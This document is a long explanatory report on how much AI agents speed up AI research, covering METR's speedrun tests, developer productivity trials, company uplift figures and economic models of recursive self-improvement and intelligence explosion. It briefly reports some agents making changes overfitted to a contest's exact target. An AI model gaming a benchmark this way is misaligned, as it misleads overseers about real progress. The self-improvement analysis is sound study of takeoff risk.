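Cunningham and Shetty of METR explain this pattern by comparing researchers to people picking apples, and an agent to a short robot that picks quickly but can only reach the lower branches. The robot may find apples that people have missed, but once those branches are bare, running it again gains very little.

Let q be the share of the apples that the agent can reach. Let H and A be the amounts spent on people and on the agent, and let h and a be the rates at which each finds apples for a given amount of money. The share of apples still on the tree is then

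q × e^(−hH − aA) + (1 − q) × e^(−hH).

The first term covers the low apples, which both people and the agent can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick. Suppose the agent can reach 40 per cent of the tree and picks ten times as fast as people for the same money, with a = 1 and h = 0.1 per $1,000. The table shows the share of the apples that each would pick working alone.

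| Money spent | People alone | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 25% |
| $2,000 | 18% | 35% |
| $5,000 | 39% | 40% |
| $10,000 | 63% | 40% |
| $20,000 | 86% | 40% |

The agent is well ahead at first, but people overtake it at about $5,100. A sensible manager would stop the agent earlier, when the next dollar would pick as many apples if spent on people. Setting the two rates equal gives

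A = (1/a) × ln(q(a − h) / ((1 − q)h)),

which is ln 6 here, or about $1,790. By then the agent has picked a third of the apples, for which people would have needed about $4,050. Spending another $1,790 on the agent would add less than 6 per cent of the tree.

After the switch to people, they make the same fraction of the remaining improvements per dollar as they always did, so the agent has brought only a one-time gain. A better model can make harder improvements and bring another such gain, so frequent new models could still add up to faster growth.

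Cunningham and Shetty also sketch a version in which the apples make the robot taller, as happens when agents improve the software used to train their successors. If the robot grows a little, it can reach a few more apples. The growth sustains itself if those apples make the robot grow by more than it did the first time. This depends on how many apples hang just above the robot's current reach, which nobody has measured for AI research.

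Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that their model leaves out a lot. In practice, a person's discovery can create new opportunities for agents, and the help agents give people may matter more than what agents find alone. The estimates of how much agents can do are also rough. The paper puts what they could add to a well-optimised program in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one place and around a month in another.

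### What does a 1 per cent speed-up cost?

In July, METR (2026) tried to replace such guesses with a measurement on NanoGPT. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and people would make equal progress, with the agent doing better on smaller budgets and people on larger ones. In the apple example, the horizon is $5,100.

The METR researchers first estimated what it costs people to achieve each 1 per cent speed-up. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 142 hours on six records, including time on failed ideas. Those records gave a total speed-up of 9.8 per cent, or 14 hours for each 1 per cent. The researchers then used a language model to estimate, from the code, the hours spent on all the recent records. Its estimates were too low for the six known cases, so the researchers raised them all by 58 per cent, which gave about 16 hours for each 1 per cent. At $150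 an hour, they rounded the cost to $2,500.

This cost stayed about the same while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, though the METR researchers doubt that it would stay level over a wider range. In chip research, by contrast, Bloom and colleagues found that each doubling took more people than the last.

The researchers then gave six models the record program from March 2026, which trained the network in 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 H100 chips and up to five days, and spent up to about $10,000 on the model and its experiments. The final programs from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were no faster when the researchers retested them, and their apparent gains were random variation in the timings. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the largest real speed-up, about 1.5 per cent, and GPT-5.5 achieved about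 1 per cent.

By the end of its run, Opus 4.8 had spent about $10,000 on an improvement that people would have made for less than $4,000. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, and a better setup could probably have reduced that. But METR doesn't expect a better setup to raise the maximum speed-up, because the agents' gains had largely levelled off.

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and thought about 70 per cent of the ideas were good enough to accept. Those ideas contributed only 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's. He liked how GPT-5.5 had reorganised data loading, but described the agents' changes as mostly "fiddling with knobs". He would have rejected some, such as a rule that froze part of the network just before the end, because they were too closely fitted to the contest's exact target.

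The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If people could achieve a 1 per cent improvement for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall from $3,300 to $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. Earlier agents had also contributed to the starting program, so they may already have made some of the easier improvements. The conclusion that the agents added little is more reliable than any exact horizon, because people had put an estimated $250,000 of labour into the contest.

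### Later models on a related contest

The Decoder pointed out that the METR study did not cover several newer models. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* includes them, using a different version of the speedrun. Prime Intellect is an AI company, and some of the runs used its own agent software.

In this version, contestants try to reduce the number of training steps instead of the training time. They may change only how the weights start out and how the program adjusts them. The agents had no internet access. They began with a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. Over 153 runs with 18 models, Claude Fable 5 did best, reaching 2,726 steps and closing 82 per cent of the gap. Opus 5 closed 54 per cent, Opus 4.8 39 per cent and GPT-5.5 only 8 per cent.

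The published results also allow a comparison between each model's first day and the rest of its best run.

| Model | Steps saved on the first day | Steps saved after that | Steps saved per later day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 280 | 284 in 7.7 days | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 245 | 125 in 1.9 days | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 110 | 162 in 2.0 days | 81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 130 | 118 in 5.1 days | 23 |

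All four slowed down, as the apple-picking model predicts, but Fable 5 was still finding improvements after a week. It also got much further than Opus 4.8, which METR had found to be the best of the six models it tested. Better models seem to get further. The important unknown is how much further each generation will get than the last.

None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Nearly all the models found similar ideas, most of them close to published ones, and the better models stood out mainly by running better experiments. They rechecked doubtful results before discarding an idea, and returned to rejected ideas after other parts of the program had changed. Fable 5 found pairs of changes that did harm separately but helped together. These are useful research skills, though they help more in a contest with a quick, exact score than in most research. Prime Intellect itself says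 that methods from such a contest may not work for training large models.

People can also regain the lead. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), two agents spent two weeks on the same kind of problem and made about 10,000 training runs. The better one reached 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990. By the time of the later test, the human record was down to 2,600. This fits a pattern in which AI makes faster progress at first and people eventually overtake it, although the contributors to the human record may have had help from AI.

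## How much faster does AI make the people who develop AI?

Agents worked alone in the speedrun tests, but at the companies that develop AI they mostly work for people, who choose the tasks and decide what to do with the results. The relevant measure there is uplift, the factor by which a tool multiplies the output of a person or a team. A team with an uplift of 2 does in one year what would otherwise take it two.

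The most careful experiments on how much AI speeds up programmers cover small groups outside the AI companies, and some of the tools the programmers used are now well out of date. The figures from inside the companies are newer and more relevant, but they come mostly from the companies themselves, which define them in several ways.

### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers from February to June 2025, Fortune reported. IBM's article *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") describes the method. Each developer listed real tasks they already needed to do, from fixing bugs to adding features. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When they could, most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers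 recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

Random assignment avoids two weaknesses of the older evidence. The same people work with and without the tool, and nobody can reserve the most suitable jobs for the tool, as the Service Bureau may have done with FORTRAN.

In the trial, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent, so the true slowdown may have been slight. The developers had expected AI to speed them up by 24 per cent, and after the trial they still believed that it had sped them up by 20 per cent, according to IBM. People can evidently be wrong about whether a tool is helping them, which is a reason to be careful with the self-reported figures below.

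The result is out of date as a measure of what AI can do for programmers, because the models were several generations older than the ones in the speedrun tests. The developers had also worked on their projects for years, so an assistant could probably help them less than it could have helped a newcomer.

### Developers who refuse to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first one. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18 per cent for the returning developers and by 4 per cent for the new ones. The confidence interval runs from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the returning developers, and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the new ones, so neither estimate rules out no effect.

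An 18 per cent cut in time means working about 1.2 times as fast. But the researchers consider this a poor estimate of the true effect, because by then many developers disliked working without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

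Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of the gain from AI. Suppose a developer has nine ordinary tasks that take 10 hours each by hand and 9.5 with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 87.5, or by about a fifth. If the developer keeps the 20-hour task out of the trial, the measured saving is only 5 per cent.

METR had also reduced the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken, since they worked on something else while an agent was running. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

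*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates the missing cases and gives them the same weight as what METR observed. Using values that deliberately lean towards a large effect, it finds a speed-up of about 20 per cent. Its author does not offer this as a best guess, and an analysis of people who took part provides little evidence about enthusiasts who stayed away, the programmers most like the staff of an AI company.

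### What technical workers believe

People who would refuse to join a trial may still answer a survey. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders.

Survey respondents estimated their gains in speed and value separately. If a researcher uses AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a day, the gain in speed is large, but the gain in value is small if the display hardly matters to the project. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, while the median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. In one version, respondents estimated how long they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI. In another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have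 to hire to replace them.

Respondents estimated their gain in value at 2 times in March 2026 and, looking back, at 1.3 times in March 2025. They expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027, a smaller increase than in the previous year. The 2025 estimate is hard to reconcile with the first trial, which measured a slowdown at about the same time, though with different people.

The answers are probably too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people the researchers emailed responded, and they may have been unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed a gain of ten times or more on at least two questions. The researchers could look at public work by two of them, and were confident that both had overstated their gains.

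On the other hand, the median respondent said they would give up 29 per cent of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because the employer gets most of the benefit. The researchers suggest making the question real by taking AI away from some respondents for a month. Yudkowsky proposed a similar test, in which some chip engineers have to use older computers.

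### From code to finished products

Counting what programmers produce avoids relying on their memory, but the measured speedup depends heavily on what is counted. He and colleagues (July 2026) followed 802 developers and found that they submitted pull requests (batches of changes for others to approve) at 2.09 times their earlier rate. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, while software releases rose by only 30 per cent.

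Amdahl's formula can reconcile the last two numbers. If coding was about 36 per cent of a team's original work, and the rest, such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing, takes as long as before, then writing code 2.8 times as fast makes releases come 1.3 times as fast. That share is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Teams may be putting more into each release, in which case a count of releases understates the gain, or much of the additional code may be of little use.

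A study of one project suggests that some programmers now do much more with AI than they could without it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It used language models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each accepted change. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors did more than 24 hours' worth of work, by these estimates, on 8 per cent of their working days, up from 2 per cent a year earlier.

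Nobody could have done that much in a day without help. But Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved because, without AI, engineers would have built less or something different. The same caveat applies to Sumner's estimate for Bun and to the trillions that companies supposedly save by using open source.

### Anthropic's figures for its own staff

AI companies have published several measures of how much their own models contribute. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code its staff merged, or accepted into the company's shared software. This figure doesn't measure how much time anyone saved. A programmer who spends a morning explaining a change and an afternoon checking the result may save very little, even if Claude wrote every line.

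Anthropic also said that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If both figures cover the same code, people at Anthropic wrote up to 1.6 times as much themselves as before (a fifth of 8), and Claude wrote the rest.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what the eightfold rise implies for research. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so the gain in research must be smaller. He assumed each line was as useful and concise as before 2025, and applied several standard economic models. All of them gave an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone. He notes that others at METR disagree.

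A common model of this general type shows how the calculation can work. Suppose a researcher's output is

R = C^a × N^(1 − a),

where C is the amount of code written, N is the amount of all other work, and a is the weight of coding. In this model, a is also the share of working time that a researcher would do best to spend on coding, however fast the coding goes. If code rises 8-fold and the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^a.

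| Weight of coding, a | Rise in research output |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 times |
| 0.33 | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 2.8 times |
| 0.7 | 4.3 times |

The model assumes that more code can partly make up for a shortage of other inputs. A reader of Kwa's note pointed out that if every experiment instead needs fixed amounts of code and thought, and coding and thinking each used to take half the time, even instant coding could only double the number of experiments and the amount of useful code. An eightfold rise in code would then be possible only if much of the new code were waste.

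Some of the extra code may be wasted. Another comment on the note describes a team that can now test more product ideas in code, and more cheaply, but finds good ones only about as often as before. Line counts have been misleading since FORTRAN, and agents can write more code than necessary. Carlini had to assign one of his agents to merge duplicated code. So the eightfold rise is good evidence that coding at Anthropic has changed a great deal, but it supports an uplift of 2 only if the new code is nearly as valuable as the old.

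Anthropic has also asked its staff to estimate their own uplift from AI. Earlier in 2026, it reported a figure of about 4 times. By October, employees using the company's best internal model put their uplift at around 12 times on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The answers came from informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the answers very weak evidence, since people gave them with little effort and a person's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

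METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier staff survey in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It objected to the sample size and to the wording and coarseness of the questions, and cited its own findings that people answer such questions badly. The surveys for two earlier models had fewer than 20 respondents each.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude was "leading" 26 per cent of its model research and development. By the company's definition, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, this means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise it. According to Inc. Russia, the share had been under 1 per cent in February, and by August AI played a substantial part in more than 90 per cent of the research work.

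The growth is striking, but the 26 per cent is a share of the work, not a gain in speed. If the tasks Claude leads took people no time and nothing else changed, Amdahl's formula would give a speed-up of 1.35 times. If supervising those tasks took half as long as doing them did, the speed-up would be 1.15 times. Any larger gain would have to come from the tasks in which Claude assists people but does not lead.

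### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide which systems to train and release. The definition doesn't include a minimum success rate.

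The company's other figures mostly measure how much its researchers use agents. In mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a person worked. By November, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote about it, the average was nearly six, up from about half a day at the start of the year, Inc. Russia reports. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day in August, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. A second OpenAI report with data to October, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), puts the median at $2,400 a day and the heaviest tenth of users at $23,000 or more.

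These figures measure inputs, so an agent that runs all night and fails counts for more than one that succeeds in ten minutes. They do show that researchers at OpenAI think the agents are worth using, although the researchers don't pay for them.

OpenAI also reports that its researchers now run more experiments per person than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. It adds that its computing power has grown a lot over the same period, so agents can't account for the whole increase. Some of the best evidence that agents help is that fewer people now post in an internal technical support channel, and that one team has stopped holding office hours for researchers whose experiments won't run.

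Success rates come closer to measuring useful work. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed on their own.

| Estimated human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

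Agents' success rates varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that run finished models. Having an agent monitor a run frees a person for other work, but monitoring also requires the fewest decisions of the three tasks. In the September data, very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning, and a person had to step in at least once in over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks.

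Ramez Naam, who had argued from the example of chip makers, read OpenAI's September data on real research tasks as flat, with no sign of acceleration. The October figures suggest otherwise, though they may not cover the same tasks. They also depend on what researchers choose to delegate. The success rate can rise without the agents improving if people learn which tasks agents do well, and it can fall even as agents improve if people give them harder tasks.

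OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its people. A team that considers six people with agents equal to ten without them believes that agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. This is far below 12 and within the range of METR's survey. People may give more sober answers when they have to imagine losing colleagues, although the trade was hypothetical.

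### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

These measures all concern people or tasks, and a company could score well on them without its models improving any faster. Anthropic has set a threshold for the company as a whole, which Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes as the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity in its AI development.

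In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in a private version of the report, where its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above 2.

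METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The estimates are too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to mean much. Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but it understated the uncertainty.

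Later estimates vary around the same level. Two of those in the table come from system cards, the documents in which Anthropic describes a new model's tests and risks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi compares these two with METR's.

| Assessment in 2026 | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Less than 2 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 times |
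| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 times |
| METR, October | 1.9 times |

METR's estimate is the best outside evidence so far. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 staff. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number for each model. From October 2025, the index rose 1.9 times as fast as it had before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This estimate is higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included newer, unreleased models.

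The interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in fitting a line to the scores. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the researchers would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae explains that the index may overstate general improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period.

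It is harder to say how much of this is due to AI. METR is confident that Anthropic did not speed up by increasing its training compute faster than before. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration in late 2025, but Rodriguez reports that METR did not think such causes could explain why it lasted. The researchers attribute about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but stress that this figure is very uncertain. If it means 80 per cent of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.8, or to only 1.24 using the low estimate of 1.3 for the overall pace.

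A person can work 12 times as fast while their company moves only twice as fast. By Amdahl's formula, a 12-fold speed-up of 55 per cent of the work makes the whole twice as fast, and the rest can include waiting for training runs, which an AI assistant can't shorten. The 12-fold figure is also probably too high. METR's interviewees said that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and only to a small extent by working on its own.

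The twofold acceleration is relative to Anthropic's pace between March 2024 and October 2025, when its programmers were already using AI. The total effect of AI could therefore be somewhat larger than this estimate. But it might not be, since the developers in the first METR trial were also using AI in that period and it slowed them down.

The index suggests a faster rate of progress, but one year is too short to tell whether the new rate is steady or still rising. Anthropic's training compute also kept growing, though no faster than before, so the acceleration did not happen on a fixed supply of chips.

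### What the companies do not report

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative. The researchers were free to publish their main conclusions and to say what kind of evidence was missing. They acknowledge that much of the removed evidence can plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that neither they nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to combine it.

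Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which he thought would increase the risks METR was worried about. He promised a report with the company's own analysis. His argument is reasonable, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the most important question, how much of the acceleration AI caused.

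In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a 2026 paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found that no leading laboratory systematically reports what share of its research is automated, how much computing power it gives to experiments directed by AI, or how much of the improvement in its models comes from AI's ideas. They also found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

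The missing figure on ideas would be especially useful because the published counts of code, hours and dollars do not distinguish an agent that only carries out a researcher's ideas faster from one that also has good ideas of its own. The gain from the first kind may end once the researcher becomes the bottleneck, while the gain from the second could continue. AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, states that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

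On the same day, AISI published its directors' warning to the British prime minister, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to Inc. Russia, the directors point out that companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some, so governments learn late what AI can do. Much of the data in the letter is the developers' own estimates. AISI plans to propose voluntary standards for reporting on automated research, while OpenAI has argued that such reporting should be compulsory.

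More data might not end the disagreement. *When AI Builds AI*, which summarises a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025, reports that the public evidence comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. The participants wanted better indicators but disagreed about whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. They held different assumptions about how AI research works, and the same new data could be consistent with several of them.

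## Under what conditions would better tools make progress accelerate by itself?

METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before. The pace could stay at this new level or keep rising, depending on how much each improvement in AI helps people and machines find the next one, and how much harder the next one is to find.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) combines these two forces in one model and distinguishes three possible outcomes that people often confuse. In the first, AI systems become able to do all the research that improves AI, at the same cost as people. In the second, called self-sustaining acceleration, progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs. In the third, which the paper calls an intelligence explosion, capability becomes infinite in a finite time, at least in the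 equations.

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, so "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems add to the research workforce, which builds better AI systems, which add to it again. It also points out that computer chips and chip-design tools formed a feedback loop. That loop never led to runaway progress, so a feedback loop alone isn't enough, and the outcome depends on how strong the loop is.

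### Growth when ideas get harder to find

The model starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for innovation in general. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency. If researchers halve the computing power it takes to train a model to a given level, A doubles. For example, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 700-fold by 2026. The rate of improvement, written Ȧ, is

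Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1 − β),

where L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

Ȧ / A = L^λ / A^β.

If L stays the same and β is above zero, growth slows as efficiency (A) rises. With β = 0.5, for instance, the growth rate halves each time A quadruples. Growth would speed up by itself only if β were negative, so that each discovery made the next one easier. Bloom and colleagues found that discoveries instead get harder in industries from farming to chips, and Cunningham and colleagues cite studies that found the same in software and AI algorithms.

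Companies can keep efficiency (A) growing at a steady rate by adding researchers (L). L^λ then has to rise as fast as A^β, so A grows λ/β times as fast as L. This ratio is the return to research. If efficiency grows 20 per cent a year while the number of researchers grows 10 per cent, the return is about 2.

### Adding AI to the loop

In the next step of the model, AI does some of the research. Research effort, R, now combines people, AI agents and computing power for experiments, and it replaces L in the equation. More efficient algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and the extra effort produces more efficient algorithms. To find out whether this loop can keep speeding up on its own, Cunningham and colleagues hold the number of people and chips fixed. They find that it can if

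return to research × elasticity of research effort to capability × elasticity of capability to efficiency > 1.

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input changes by 1 per cent. Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. The elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency gives the resulting rise in capability, and the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability gives the resulting rise in effort. The return to research then gives the rise in efficiency that this extra effort can support without growth slowing. If that rise is more than 1 per cent, the extra effort outweighs the extra difficulty of research and growth speeds up.

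The product, P, plays the same role as k did for compilers. If the number of researchers keeps growing, the loop multiplies the long-run growth rate by 1 / (1 − P), so a P of 0.5 doubles it. A twofold speed-up like Anthropic's could therefore come from a loop too weak to sustain itself. In that case, progress would slow again if the company stopped adding people and chips.

### Is the loop strong enough now?

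Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers on the condition. They use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. The main inputs to research, staff and chips, have also roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which each tripling of training compute adds about 7 points, whatever the starting level. They assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency would add the same amount, since it lets a company train a model as if it had three times the compute. In their units, the elasticity of capability to efficiency is therefore about 6.5.

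The product then exceeds 1 if the remaining elasticity is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that each extra point on the index, which is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

This remaining elasticity is the hardest of the three to measure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with Claude Code. Studies from that time found no clear gain from AI, but Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift. Spreading that gain over 16 points gives ln 4 / 16, or about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

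Suppose new algorithms raise efficiency by 10 per cent, which adds 0.62 points to the index. If each point raises research effort by 9 per cent, effort rises by about 5.5 per cent. In the simplest case, where λ and β are both 1, the research also becomes 10 per cent harder, so the growth rate of efficiency falls by about 4 per cent. At 15 per cent per point the two effects would cancel, and at 20 per cent the growth rate would rise by about 3 per cent.

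The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Only the first row of the table comes from Cunningham and colleagues. The other rows come from changing one or two values in their formula.

| Assumptions | Rise in research effort needed per point | Actual rise per point | Product, P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Uplift of 2 times, not 4 | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
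| Efficiency grows 10-fold a year, not 3-fold | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
| Both of these changes | 7% | 4% | 0.59 |
| Research inputs grow 5-fold a year, not 3-fold | 23% | 9% | 0.38 |
| The whole fourfold uplift came in the last 8 points | 15% | 17% | 1.13 |

The third row is plausible. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study and covers only the main phase of training. For the whole process of making a model, one later estimate is 3.5 times a year and another is 10. If 10 is right and nothing else changes, the same survey answer implies the loop is already self-sustaining.

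The fifth row could also be realistic. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and efficiency is growing more slowly than effort, the return to research is below 1.

The last row is the most relevant to the present. An average over 16 points may not show a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the elasticity to be increasing. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

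The 9 per cent figure may be too high, though. The fourfold figure is an estimate by Anthropic employees, who were describing Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the 16-point distance is based on Opus 4.8. It also covers only the work people do. If salaries make up about a third of research costs, as one estimate for training AI models suggests, making people four times as productive multiplies total research effort by only about 1.6, or 3 per cent per point.

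In Anthropic's October staff polls, employees reported twice the uplift they had reported with Claude Mythos 5. If the company's research effort had also doubled, that would be above the threshold as long as the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5. But the polls are weak evidence that research effort doubled.

### Why compilers and chips fell short

The condition also shows why a self-compiling compiler doesn't make progress accelerate by itself. Let A be the speed of the code the compiler produces. Because the compiler compiles itself, raising A makes it run faster, so the link from efficiency to capability is strong. But running faster doesn't help it invent optimisations, so the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability is zero, which makes the product zero.

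Compiler writers benefit a little from faster compilers. If they spend 5 per cent of their time waiting for code to compile, a compiler that is 1 per cent faster raises their research effort by about 0.05 per cent. The loop would then sustain itself only if the return to research were above 20. A coding agent that could invent optimisations would strengthen this middle link directly.

Chips are a less obvious case, because the return to research was high. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that each doubling of total research spending halved the cost of computing about seven times for hardware in general and about five times for graphics chips. They warn that these figures may be somewhat too high. With a return of 5, a chip that was 1 per cent better needed to raise research effort by only 0.2 per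 cent.

Yudkowsky guessed that with ten-year-old computers, Intel's engineers would take only one extra month per doubling, which implies much less than that. Ten years of progress is roughly a hundredfold improvement, so a 1 per cent better chip would raise research effort by only about 0.01 per cent, and P would be about 0.06. The true figure was probably higher, since he seems to have underrated the tools, but better chips did little for research on materials and factory machines.

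### Why an acceleration might not last

A feedback loop that meets the condition for self-acceleration today may not meet it next year, because the elasticities can change. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is likely to progress in what they call growth spurts.

Some parts of the software have limited room to improve. If a kernel uses 50 per cent of a chip's theoretical speed, it can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Other algorithms have improved by factors of hundreds or thousands and may still have much room to improve. Acceleration that comes mainly from tuning kernels should therefore end sooner than acceleration that comes from better training methods.

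AI may also improve only some parts of a process that needs all of them. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can make only the second more efficient. As the second step's share of the total shrinks, further improvements to it help less.

| Times AI has doubled the second step's efficiency | Share of total cost in the second step | Overall gain so far |
|---|---|---|
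| 0 | 50% | None |
| 1 | 33% | 1.3 times |
| 2 | 20% | 1.6 times |
| 3 | 11% | 1.8 times |

The loop weakens as this share falls. If P is 1.6 at the start, it drops to about 1.1 after one doubling and 0.6 after two. By then training as a whole is only 1.6 times as efficient as it was at the start, and the spurt is over unless AI also learns to improve the first step.

Agents are likely to help most where they can check a result cheaply, as in the NanoGPT contest, and least where checking requires a long, expensive training run, as with a new network design. Progress by the agents in METR's test levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. This is consistent with an early limit on what agents can achieve, though the test covered only one small, heavily tuned program.

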